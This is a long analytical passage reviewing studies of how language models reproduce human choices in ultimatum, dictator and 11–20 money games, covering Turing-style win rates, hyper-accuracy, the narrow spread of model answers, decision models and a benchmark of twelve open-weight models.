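The gap of 40 percentage points between the two kinds of mixed pair accounts for about a sixth of the variance in their responses to a $2 offer. The average acceptance rate across both kinds of pair is 40%, so the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, of which the gap contributes 0.04. In the dictator games that Bilén and colleagues pooled, sex explained less than 1% of the variance in giving. Although the games differ, that result makes such a strong effect surprising in an imitation of people.

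Aher and colleagues call their result consistent with the "chivalry hypothesis", that men are more accepting when the other player is a woman, but note that human findings vary. The name comes from Eckel and Grossman's *Chivalry and Solidarity in Ultimatum Games* (2001), which found that people were more likely to accept a given offer if it came from a woman. The simulation reproduced this result but not two others. Women in the human experiment accepted offers more often than men did, whereas simulated women accepted them less often. Pairs of women in the human experiment almost always reached an agreement, but in the simulation they behaved much like pairs of men.

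Other experiments do not support chivalry. *Gender Differences in the Ultimatum Game* (Solnick, 2001) found the reverse, with both men and women demanding more from a female proposer. *Revisiting gender differences in ultimatum bargaining* (Li, Qin and Houser, 2018) repeated Solnick's experiment at a large American university and a large Chinese one, and found little evidence of gender differences at either. In the two-person bargaining game of *Gender pairing and bargaining* (2009), a player's sex had no significant effect by itself, but same-sex pairs retaliated more than mixed pairs.

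These studies use different rules, and their results may depend on what players know about each other. D'Exelle, Gutekunst and Riedl (2020), in *The Effect of Gender and Gender Pairing on Bargaining*, found gender differences only when they disclosed the participants' identities. A prompt with titles and surnames also discloses identities, so some gender effect would be plausible. But the human studies disagree about whether the effect exists and which direction it takes, and a 40-point gap that matches part of one study is weak evidence that the model is imitating human behavior. The model may instead have learned the gap from what people write about men and women.

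Changing a responder's name also changes more than one thing. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, note that Americans associate some names with lower social status or a criminal record as well as with a racial group. They recommend using a wider variety of names and adding more realistic detail about each person. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) instead uses one name, Jerry, for all its simulated ultimatum responders. It is a common name, chosen to avoid the effects that Aher and colleagues had reported. This removes an unwanted influence, but any variety among the responders must then come from sampling.

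### Answers that are too accurate

The last of the four Turing Experiments gave a clearer sign that simulated answers vary less than human ones. It was about the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average or median of many people's guesses is often close to the truth even when most of the guesses are not. Aher and colleagues put ten general-knowledge questions to 1,500 simulated people, this time including some with the title "Mx." The prompt included instructions not to look anything up and to guess if unsure. An earlier study had asked 52 people five of the same questions.

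The table compares those people with three OpenAI models. The first, davinci, was the largest version of GPT-3 without post-training to follow instructions. The other two are later models, listed in order of release. Each cell gives the median answer, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets after it.

| Question and true answer | People | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
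|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human: 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (180) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C: 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit: 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars: 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 366 (322) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s: 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (2) | 343 (0) |

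With text-davinci-003, most simulated people gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, which Aher and colleagues call the hyper-accuracy distortion. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also had an interquartile range of zero on every question. The spread of davinci's answers was much closer to people's, wider on three of the five questions and narrower on two. The experiment can't show whether davinci was guessing as people do or had simply learned fewer of the facts. The researchers suspected that post-training caused the distortion, but OpenAI had not released the details needed to check.

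The spread of answers changed as well as their accuracy. At least half of the people simulated by text-davinci-002 gave the same wrong number of chromosomes in a dog, 38 instead of 78. In all, the model's answers to seven of the ten questions had an interquartile range of zero. The same model produced the humanlike acceptance curve, so a realistic average in one task did not guarantee realistic variety in another. In an economic game, where no answer is correct, the corresponding failure would be every player making the same offer, whether or not people commonly choose it.

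### Later models

Other researchers soon found similar uniformity. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports a "correct answer" effect in some of the psychology experiments it repeated with GPT-3.5, in which the model's answers varied little or not at all. One of these was a moral dilemma with no agreed correct answer. Anthis and colleagues describe a test using a money game. Each player requests between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one point below the opponent's. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

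Models do not always have more accurate knowledge than people, however. In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026), a small fine-tuned model correctly answered 81% of the core questions in a German knowledge test, compared with 63% for the human participants. On another 24 questions it did slightly worse than the participants, at 60% against 65%. Giving a model much more information about a person than a title and surname also does not necessarily restore the spread of human answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, but the simulated answers to new questions still varied less than the real ones.

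The large effect of titles did not reappear in a later ultimatum experiment, though this was not a direct replication. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, told Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, to play as Joseph or Kelly. They repeated each combination 100 times at temperature 1. The lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time was about 1.52 for male responders and 1.46 for female ones, in games with 2 to 10 units of money. The men were therefore very slightly more demanding than the women, whereas in the earlier simulation they had been much more accepting.

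Without a gendered persona, Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer. Corazzini and colleagues estimated its aversion to receiving less than the other player at 0.45, below the human range of about 0.6 to 1.0, and its aversion to receiving more at 0.54, above the human range of 0.2 to 0.3. These estimates combine games with very different amounts to divide. With 2 units, the smallest positive offer is an equal split, which almost any human responder would accept, but with 10 units it is 1 out of 10, which many people would reject.

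## Chatbots compared with 88,595 human players

Aher and colleagues could compare their simulated responders only with summary findings from textbooks. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared whole distributions of choices, using data from 88,595 people. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as they were in March 2023, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. But later studies, including one from November 2026, use the same human data and much the same method.

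### The classroom data and the equal split

The human choices come from MobLab, a platform for running economic experiments in classrooms. They cover 15,236 sessions in 59 countries between 2015 and 2023, though roughly three fifths of the sessions were in the United States. Most of the players were college or high school students. The sample is far larger than any in the cross-cultural studies, but it includes nobody from groups like the Machiguenga or the Hadza.

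Each chatbot played each role 30 times in separate sessions at temperature 1. The prompt addressed the chatbot as a player with $100 and asked how it would like to divide the money. A default instruction also described it as a helpful assistant. This setup asks for the assistant's own choice, so pure imitation is less likely to appear than in the third-person stories that Aher and colleagues used.

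GPT-4 gave $50 every time, both as dictator and as proposer in the ultimatum game. Human choices had several peaks. The average human dictator gave about $26, and many gave nothing, which neither chatbot ever did. GPT-3.5's gifts varied more than GPT-4's and averaged $35. Their standard error implies a standard deviation of about $13.50, roughly half the 25 points estimated earlier for human dictators.

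As a responder, GPT-4 most often set $1 as the smallest offer it would accept, with a second peak at $50. Fewer than a fifth of the human players would accept as little as $1.

Mei and colleagues also calculated what each player would earn against randomly chosen humans. Human proposers and responders paired at random would together earn an average of $68.70 of the $100 available, so about 31% of offers must fail, roughly twice the 16% rejection rate in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and co-authors. The classroom players stated their minimum in advance, a method associated with lower acceptance in the meta-analysis. An offer of $50 succeeds 92% of the time and earns the proposer about $46, compared with $33.51 for the average human proposer. A simulated population of GPT-4 proposers, all offering half, would therefore have far fewer failed bargains than a human one.

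### A win rate that rewards the most common answer

The "Turing test" in this study compares a chatbot's choice with that of a random human, without any conversation. It uses the win rate from the first section and counts a tie if the two choices are equally common.

Let q_k be the share of a model's answers that fall on option k, and G_k the share of humans who chose something less common than k. The win rate is then

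win rate = Σ q_k G_k.

In the invented population, G is 0.50 for an offer of 50, 0.25 for 40, 0.10 for 30 and zero for 10. These values give the win rates in the first section, which are 50% for a model that always offers 50 and about 33% for a random human. Liang points out that because the win rate is an average of the G values, a model that always makes the most common human choice wins at least as often as one that gives any mixture of answers.

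The measure also penalizes near misses heavily. A model that always offers 40 is as close to the invented population in Wasserstein distance as one that always offers 50, but wins only 25% of the time.

Across all the games, GPT-4 won an average of 45.2% of the draws and tied 23.5%, while a random human won 39.5% and tied 21.1%. GPT-3.5 won only 30%. These averages support Mei and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 is statistically indistinguishable from a random human, in the sense that its individual choices are at least as typical as a random human's.

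The two games about dividing money show that a high score on this test implies little about matching the human distribution. As proposer in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 won 66% of the draws, tied 34% and never lost, because it offered half, the most common human offer. As dictator it won 46%, tied 21% and lost 34%. The losses suggest that about a third of the human dictators made a choice more common than half, presumably giving nothing, which fits Engel's figure of 36%. GPT-4 still beat the human win rate of about 40%, so it scored as more humanlike than the human dictators. But its average gift was $24 higher than theirs. The Wasserstein distance is at least the gap between averages, so GPT-4's distribution was at least 24 points out of 100 from the human one.

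In a footnote, Mei and colleagues consider an interrogator who also knows how the model behaves. They write that if the model always makes the most common choice and people vary, this interrogator would pick out the model every time. That is true only when the two choices differ. In the invented population, half of the humans also offer 50, so the interrogator has to guess half the time and is right 75% of the time overall. More draws would quickly remove almost all doubt, because the chance that ten randomly chosen humans would all offer 50 is less than one in a thousand.

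A conversational Turing test doesn't measure spread either, since a system can pass by playing one convincing character. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that interrogators did no better than chance at telling three suitably prompted AI systems from people.

### One person asked thirty times

Most people in the data made one choice in each role, so the human spread reflects differences between people. A chatbot's 30 answers are more like one person answering the same question 30 times. Mei and colleagues therefore considered a difference between the two distributions uninformative in itself, and they did not treat GPT-4's narrow range of answers as evidence that it fails to behave like a human.

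The law of total variance supports part of this argument, because asking one person the same question repeatedly measures only within-person variance. We should expect thirty similar answers from a single person with settled views.

The argument supports the claim that GPT-4 resembles a human being, but it doesn't support pure imitation. The prompt gives no information about the player, so under the mixture formula each session should be a new draw from the kinds of people who might be playing, and 30 sessions should look like 30 people. If all the answers look like one person's, the model has put nearly all its weight on a single character, which is the assistant hypothesis rather than pure imitation.

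Whether GPT-4 plays like one person is still worth testing, because a failed imitation of a population could also produce narrow answers. The most direct test would be to have many people play the same game repeatedly and see whether 30 identical splits are normal for an individual. The studies of stable preferences suggest that people are only moderately consistent, since about a quarter of the Swiss students changed type between sessions. But those students faced many different choices, and someone who believes in equal division might well give $50 every time. People also remember their earlier answers, while the chatbot starts each session with no memory of the previous ones.

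Consistency across roles is a more practical test. Someone who cared equally about both players' payoffs and preferred an even split would give $50 as dictator and accept $1 as responder, because refusing would cost the players $100 in total. GPT-4's most common answers in the two roles could therefore come from one coherent person. That person would not give the answer at the second peak, a minimum of $50 as responder, because it means rejecting $49 and leaving both players with nothing. GPT-4's responder answers look like those of at least two people with different principles.

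Mei and colleagues estimated how much weight the chatbots put on each player's payoff. Equal weights best described the chatbots over all the games, but pure selfishness fit best for the ultimatum game alone. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4's preferences changed between games. A selfish proposer and a fair one could both offer half, because offering half is profitable when many responders reject less.

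GPT-4's choices changed with the description of the player. It mostly accepted $1 when the prompt gave it the job and typical tasks of a mathematician, and mostly demanded $50 as a legislator. So it can play more than one character, though it rarely does so without being told. We don't know whether real mathematicians and legislators differ in this way, because there were no human data for each occupation. GPT-4's answers also already peaked at $1 and $50 without a description, so the occupations may just have selected one peak or the other.

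### Five chatbots as five people

If each chatbot is like one person, a group of different chatbots should resemble a small sample of people. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide data to check this in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*. They used the earlier study's prompts to collect 50 answers per role from each of five leading models of mid-2024. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between every pair of models, and between each model and the earlier study's human players.

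In a random sample, people's average distance from the population should be no greater than their average distance from each other, because the population's distribution is the average of its members' distributions. The two averages are equal if each person's own choice never varies. The chatbots, however, were on average 21.9 points from the human population but only 14.3 points from each other, or 9.6 without Gemini 1.5 Pro, the outlier.

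The models probably resemble each other because their developers used similar text and training methods, though the similarity could also be chance, as it could be among five people drawn at random. Either way, pooling several chatbots would not restore the human spread, because most of them make the same kinds of choices.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much each player's apparent preferences changed from game to game. A single person should be more consistent than a mixed population, because different members of the population can dominate in different games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.143) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.118) scored higher for inconsistency than the human players as a group (0.114). GPT-4o was about level with the humans at 0.115, and only Mistral Large 2, at 0.108, was clearly more consistent. Using a different utility function changed the order somewhat, but Claude and Gemini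 remained less consistent than the human population.

Gemini often split the money equally as dictator, but as proposer in the ultimatum game it frequently offered between $90 and $99. The researchers interpret these offers as altruism, but they may be mistakes. Game theory predicts that a selfish proposer would keep $99, so Gemini may have reported the amount it would keep instead of the amount it would offer.

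### Proposers and responders separately

Averages over several games can hide large differences between the two roles in the ultimatum game. The table gives each player's win rate against a random human, in percent. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the original study, and the others from Xie and colleagues.

| Player | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Random human | 40 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 24 |
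| GPT-4 | 66 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66 | 52 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 64 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 37 |

Five of the seven models did better than a random human as proposers, Claude only slightly. Only Llama, which typically demanded $50, a common human answer, did better than a random human as a responder. Every model except Gemini scored higher as a proposer than as a responder.

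An experiment that recorded only offers would therefore make most of these models look more humanlike than they are. Most were also less typical as responders, and the meta-analysis leads us to expect clearer cultural differences in that role.

### Newer models and random choice

Saxena and colleagues repeated the comparison in late 2026 with eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. They used the human data from the original study but left out the prisoner's dilemma, so seven roles remained. They varied the amount of reasoning for two models, which produced ten sets of results. To compare everything on one scale, they grouped the numerical answers into ten equal ranges.

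Several of the language models again had a higher win rate than humans, but every one of them was further from the human distribution than a player who chose uniformly at random. These gaps aren't in the published tables, but we can calculate them because the tables compare both the language models and uniform choice with another model, Jev. Distances are percentages of the range of possible answers, averaged over the seven roles. For example, GPT-6 Sol was 9.3 points further from the human distribution than Jev was, and Jev was 7.2 points further than uniform choice, so Sol was 16.5 points further than uniform choice. We calculated the other figures below in the same way.

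| Language model | Extra distance from people, compared with uniform choice | Win rate above that of uniform choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.3 | 26.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 12.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13.3 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 26.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 16.5 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning | 17.0 | 14.3 |
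| Gemini 3.8 Flash with low reasoning | 17.5 | 27.3 |

If people's choices were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a player who always answered 50 would be 25 points away from them on average, while a random player's choices would have the same distribution as theirs. But random choice had a win rate 14 to 33 percentage points lower than the language models did. The models had clearly learned which answers are common, but they had not learned, or did not show, how often people choose other answers.

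Models became much more capable in the three years between the two studies, but that didn't solve this problem. GPT-6 Sol's choices were further from people's than those of the much smaller Luna. The choices of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, were the closest of all when it reasoned before answering.

However, some of Qwen's 8.8-point improvement with reasoning could come from different sampling settings. The researchers followed the developer's recommendations, using a temperature of 1.0 with reasoning and 0.7 without it. Without reasoning, the program also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together covered 80% of the probability. Applied to the invented population, the settings used without reasoning would remove offers of 30 and 10 completely.

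*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, found a broadly similar pattern. It tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks that included the MobLab games and a personality survey. General-purpose language models predicted the average human response better than models trained specifically on behavioral data, but they underestimated how much responses varied. The benchmark shares several authors with the original study, so it is not a fully independent check.

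Part of that pattern has a statistical explanation. A model that gives its best guess for each person will produce answers that vary less than people's actual choices, even if the guesses are excellent. Suppose a model correctly identified each of the invented proposers as an equal splitter or a hard bargainer, and answered with the average offer for that type. Its answers would have a standard deviation of 7.5, compared with 12.4 for the actual offers. To reproduce the full spread, the model would have to draw each answer from the distribution of offers for that type instead of reporting the average. A model can therefore capture the differences between people and still give answers that vary too little, if it gives a best guess for each person.

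### Decision models

Jev belongs to a new class of systems called decision models. Developers fine-tune these models to read a description of a situation, a question and a list of options, and to return a probability for each option. The models do this in a single step, without writing any text or reasoning.

Saxena and colleagues tested ten decision models and concentrated on the four with the highest scores on a general index of decision-making: Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity. Testing each of the four in two answer formats gave 80 comparisons with the language models. The decision models were significantly closer than the language models to the human distribution in 79 comparisons, and the remaining one showed no significant difference. But every language model had a higher win rate than any of the four decision models.

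This result is less impressive when compared with random choice. Of the eight combinations of decision model and format, only five were closer to people than uniform choice was, the best by 2.4 points. Jev was further away in both formats. The four models' win rates were 4 to 9 points higher than that of uniform choice. The decision models predicted some of people's preferences, but much of their advantage over the language models came from spreading their probability more widely.

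AnyJev's results show that a model can spread its answers widely without matching human choices. AnyJev is a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B. When Qwen3.5-4B answered as a language model without reasoning, it was 17 points further from people than uniform choice. AnyJev's answers were less concentrated and did about as well as uniform choice, but they contained little information about which options people choose.

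The answer formats may also have made the decision models look worse at finding the most common human choice. In one format, they chose between the midpoints of ten ranges, which were 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 in a game with $100. They therefore could not give nothing or split the money equally, the two most common choices in Engel's data, whereas the language models could answer 50. The other format offered the ranges themselves, such as 50 to 59, and all four decision models' win rates relative to uniform choice were 1.6 to 3.6 points higher with it.

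Sampling noise favours the decision models, whose probabilities need no sampling. Even if a language model matched an evenly spread population perfectly, fifty of its answers would typically be 4 or 5 points from that population by chance. This noise could explain a small part of a language model's distance, but not a distance that exceeds that of uniform choice by 8 points or more.

### Thresholds and instructed variety

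In a separate experiment in the same study, applicants for a call-centre job had chosen between a standard job and a more flexible one at different wages. The share of applicants choosing the flexible job changed gradually with the wage gap, because they valued flexibility differently. The language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other at a particular gap, as a single applicant with one threshold would. The leading decision models produced gradual curves closer to the human ones.

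An abrupt switch fits the one-person account better than two peaks in the same role do. But the human curves leave out some variation, because Saxena and colleagues corrected for the estimated 25 to 30% of applicants who were not paying attention and chose at random. A complete imitation of the applicants would include these careless choices, but almost none of the models showed such inattention.

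In a third experiment, on household spending, the researchers gave the models 1,000 demographic profiles of real respondents. If the models' answers were narrow only because the player was not described, these profiles should have widened them. Seven of the nine sets of results were still further from the human distribution than uniform choice, this time measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Gemini 4 Argon and GLM-5.3 Flash fitted the human answers well. These findings may not apply to the games, because spending surveys differ from bargaining and the study used no personas in the games.

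It also did not report distances for the ultimatum roles alone. An average over seven roles could combine a close match for proposers with a poor one for responders, as in the 2024 results. Grouping choices into ten ranges also removes some detail, since an offer of 50 counts the same as one of 59 but differently from one of 49.

The models' training data may have included the human data, because the original study and its data were public before developers trained the models. Memorising the distribution of human choices should have brought a model's answers closer to people's, so this exposure is unlikely to explain the large distances. But the training data may also have included articles reporting that chatbots split the money equally. Those articles could lead a model to split equally, and researchers would then count that answer as the model's own preference.

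## Twelve open models facing the same ultimatum offers

The comparisons with MobLab's classroom players averaged over several games and mostly tested large commercial models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, and reported their ultimatum offers separately from their responses. The models ran on a single consumer graphics card at temperature 0.7. The test suite, SILICA, also includes several other games. The 11–20 money-request game is useful here because its human data are a whole distribution of choices.

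The study is a preprint by one author, and no independent analyst checked the code. But Bin Tareaf has published a transcript of every run and reports mistakes found during the study, such as two wrongly copied figures in the human data for the 11–20 game.

### Average offers and the spread behind them

The human reference values are the averages from the meta-analyses described earlier, 40% for ultimatum offers and 28% for dictator gifts. Bin Tareaf posted the analysis plan publicly about three hours before the first run. Under the plan, a model matched people if the 90% confidence interval for its average lay entirely within 5 points of the human figure. This is stricter than counting any nonsignificant difference as a match, because a small, noisy sample often shows no significant difference even when the true averages are far apart.

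Of the twelve models, only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average for ultimatum offers, and none matched the human average for dictator gifts. Most models played six runs of 50 ultimatum games, but R1-Distill played only three runs. The table gives each model's average offer out of 100 and the standard deviation of its run averages, both rounded to the nearest point. The last column gives the standard deviation of individual offers that would produce this variation between runs.

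| Model | Average offer | Deviation between runs | Implied deviation of individual offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (7B) | 20 | 5 | 32 to 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 5 | 32 to 39 |
| Gemma2-9B | 22 | 1 | 4 to 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | 0 | Below 4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 47 | 2 | 11 to 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | 1 | 4 to 11 |
| Phi3-mini | 49 | 1 | 4 to 11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 0 | Below 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 0 | Below 4 |
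| Qwen1.5-7B | 50 | 0 | Below 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 1 | 4 to 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 0 | Below 4 |

Averages of 50 games vary much less than single offers, so the tiny deviations between runs are compatible with a much wider spread in individual offers. If the offers are independent, the standard deviation of a run's average is the standard deviation of individual offers divided by √50 (about 7.1). A model whose offers had a standard deviation of 15 points, the figure assumed earlier for people, would show a deviation of only about 2 points between runs.

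A deviation of 1 or 2 points is therefore weak evidence that a model's offers vary little. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only six runs. A model with a spread of 15 points would show a deviation that rounds to 1 or less more than one time in five, but one that rounds to zero only about once in 500 sets of six runs. Five of the twelve models had deviations of zero, so their offers almost certainly varied much less than people's.

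R1-Distill and Qwen3-8B have the opposite problem. Their offers average near 20 with a standard deviation above 30, which would require a model to offer almost nothing most of the time and almost everything occasionally. More likely, some runs differed systematically from others, or there were too few runs to estimate the spread well. The individual offers in the published transcripts would settle this.

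Qwen2.5-14B, the only model that matched the human average, is one of the five whose offers varied little. It must have offered about 40 nearly every time, so it would not reproduce the spread of human offers.

The temperature of 0.7 cannot explain such a narrow range of offers. In the invented population, it raises the share of equal splits from 50% to 61% and reduces the standard deviation from 12.4 points to 10.8, so a model that imitated people perfectly would still vary its offers nearly as much as they do.

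Missing the human average is also only weak evidence against the imitation hypothesis, because the reference experiments, as Bin Tareaf notes, mostly involved university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. In the 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26 to 58%, so most of the twelve models have an average close to that of some human society. For example, Qwen3-8B offered 22 on average and, as a responder, accepted every offer, much like the Machiguenga. But nothing in the prompt pointed to the Machiguenga, and with so many societies to compare against, a resemblance to one of them is weak evidence of imitation.

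### The same nine offers for every responder

Each model played both roles, so a model that always offered half never had to respond to a low offer. Bin Tareaf therefore added a test in which every responder faced the same nine offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100), with twenty games per offer.

The responders faced these offers under two sets of rules. Under the standard rules, a responder who cares only about money should accept every offer. In the variant, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points, so one who cares only about money should reject offers below 40 and accept offers above 40. An offer of exactly 40 pays the same either way.

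The variant is meant to test whether a model compares payoffs or applies a memorised human threshold. Bin Tareaf takes a third of the sum as the conventional threshold for low offers. A model that had memorised it would accept offers of 33 and 37 even when rejection pays 40, whereas a model that compared the payoffs would reject them. Both would respond the same way to offers below 30 or above 40. In the original design, where the models made the offers themselves, seven of nine models never received an offer between 30 and 40.

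R1-Distill, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, came closest to maximizing its own payoff. When rejection paid 40, it rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Overall, 98% of its decisions were consistent with maximizing its payoff, compared with a median of 61% for the twelve models.

The boundary changed with the rules for five other models. The table gives the highest offer each model still generally rejected. A selfish responder's boundary would be 37 in the variant.

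| Model | Standard rules | Rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |

Unless its rejections were irregular, Qwen2.5-7B responded to the new payoffs about as well as R1-Distill. Bin Tareaf counts it among the models that moved only part of the way, but a boundary at 40 costs the responder nothing, because accepting and rejecting an offer of 40 both pay 40. Qwen2.5-14B moved in the wrong direction, and began accepting offers of 20 to 33 when rejecting them became more profitable.

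The remaining six models barely responded to the change. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in all 540 of its games, taking 10 points even when rejection would have given it 40. Phi3-mini and Llama3.1-8B rejected offers too rarely and irregularly for Bin Tareaf to locate a boundary in the variant. The other three models' boundaries did not move. Two of these models, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, rejected almost everything under the standard rules, including equal splits. Gemma2-9B also offered only 22 on average, so it would reject nearly all of its own offers.

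An overall rejection rate would hide these differences. In the variant, a model that rejected every offer would make the profitable choice on six of the nine and lose nothing on a seventh, so it could appear to follow the payoffs even if they had no effect on its choices. A model that accepted every offer would appear to be following a script.

### Remembered and calculated thresholds

Bin Tareaf describes Qwen3-32B as the clearest case of a memorised boundary. The model had no boundary under the standard rules, but when rejecting an offer earned it 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37. Accepting those two offers earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them would have, and its new boundary was close to the supposed human threshold of a third.

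A generous person might do the same, however. Assuming that the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, a responder who accepts 33 gives up 7 points, but the proposer gains 67. The preferences that Bruhin and colleagues estimated for Swiss students tell us which students would accept. Moderate altruists, the largest group, put a weight of about 0.13 on the other player's payoff when ahead and 0.065 when behind. Rejecting leaves the responder with 40 and the proposer with nothing, so its value to a moderate altruist is

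0.87 × 40 = 34.8.

The value of accepting an offer of x below 50 is

0.935x + 0.065 × (100 − x).

The two are equal when x is about 32.5. A moderate altruist would therefore reject 30 and accept 33, as Qwen3-32B did. Under the standard rules, the same person would accept every offer, because rejection leaves both players with nothing. This calculation leaves out any wish to punish an unfair proposer, which would raise the threshold. Small errors in the estimated weights would also move the threshold. Even so, either ordinary human preferences or memory could explain Qwen3-32B's choices.

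Qwen3-32B's behavior in another game further supports the memory explanation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect, and people often defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always more profitable. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Neither selfishness nor generosity would explain this, but a model that had learned the usual pattern might well repeat it.

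In a separate test, Bin Tareaf asked the models whether they recognised the experiments from the instructions, and their answers did not predict any of their behavior. This doesn't settle whether the models relied on memory, because a model might use what it has read about a game without being able to name it, or name a game without that affecting its choices.

Even if a model remembered the threshold from the standard game, applying it here would not be pure imitation of people. Paying 40 for rejection changes the situation, and people would probably respond to the change. The model would be repeating what people have written about a different game.

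Under the standard rules, a memorised threshold is harder to tell from human behavior because it could match the offer at which people start accepting. The shape of the acceptance curve is more informative, since a memorised threshold would produce an abrupt switch from rejection to acceptance, while acceptance across a population is expected to rise gradually as offers increase.

Acceptance should also rise gradually with the offer when rejection pays 40. By the calculation above, strong altruists would accept any offer above about 8 points, while behindness-averse students would accept only offers above 40. If responders had the Swiss students' mix of preferences, around four in ten would accept even the lowest offers, many more would accept from about 33, and a few would still reject 40. R1-Distill instead went from rejecting almost always to accepting as offers rose from 37 to 40. A selfish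 person would respond this way, but the two Swiss studies found few or no selfish people.

Responding correctly to incentives can thus make a model less like a human population. Bin Tareaf concludes that reasoning training seems to make a model more responsive to the situation without making it more similar to people, but this conclusion rests on one model that completed only part of the test suite. The Qwen3 models can also reason before answering, but Bin Tareaf switched that mode off. Qwen3-32B's threshold might have moved to 40 with it on.

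To test these explanations properly, researchers would need to give people the same nine offers under both sets of rules. The study has no human data for the variant, so it can show whether a model follows the payoffs but not whether the model responds to them as people would.

### Whole distributions in the 11–20 game

The 11–20 game is the money game Anthis and colleagues described, in which a player earns a bonus for asking for exactly one shekel less than the other player. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in 2012 to study how many steps ahead people reason. The simplest choice is 20, which guarantees the most money. A player who expects the other to choose 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

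Of the 108 people in the original experiment, 32% asked for 17, 30% for 18, 12% for 19 and 6% for 20. The rest asked for less than 17. Fairness has little to do with these choices, so an assistant's preference for equal division is unlikely to explain a narrow range of answers in this game.

Bin Tareaf measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's choices and this distribution, and divided it by 9, the width of the range. The table shows the results for the eleven models that had enough runs. For comparison, it also includes some simple strategies, whose distances we calculated from the human data.

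| Player | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.062 |
| Always asks for 17 | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.166 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.171 |
| Chooses at random from 11 to 20 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.218 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.218 |
| Always asks for 19 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.224 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.224 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.284 |
| Phi3-mini | 0.305 |
| Always asks for 12 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.576 |
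| Qwen3-4B | 0.637 |

Ten of the eleven models were further from people than a player who always asked for 17, and eight were further than a player who chose at random. Several models' distances match that of a player who always gives the same answer. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen1.5-7B probably asked for 19 nearly every time, and Qwen3-8B for 12, since their distances also hardly varied between runs.

Qwen3-32B was much closer to people, at a distance of 0.062. Two samples of 108 people from the same population would typically be about 0.03 apart, so this distance is small, though probably too large to be sampling noise alone. A model that always gave the same answer would be at least 0.149 away, so Qwen3-32B must have varied its requests. This was the study's closest match to a human distribution, although the model's average ultimatum offer was nearly always close to half.

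The distance fell steadily with size among the four Qwen3 models, from 0.637 for the smallest to 0.062 for the largest. But most of that improvement came from a shift in where the answers clustered, from about 12 in Qwen3-8B to about 19 in Qwen3-14B, with both clusters narrow. Only the largest model showed anything like the human spread.

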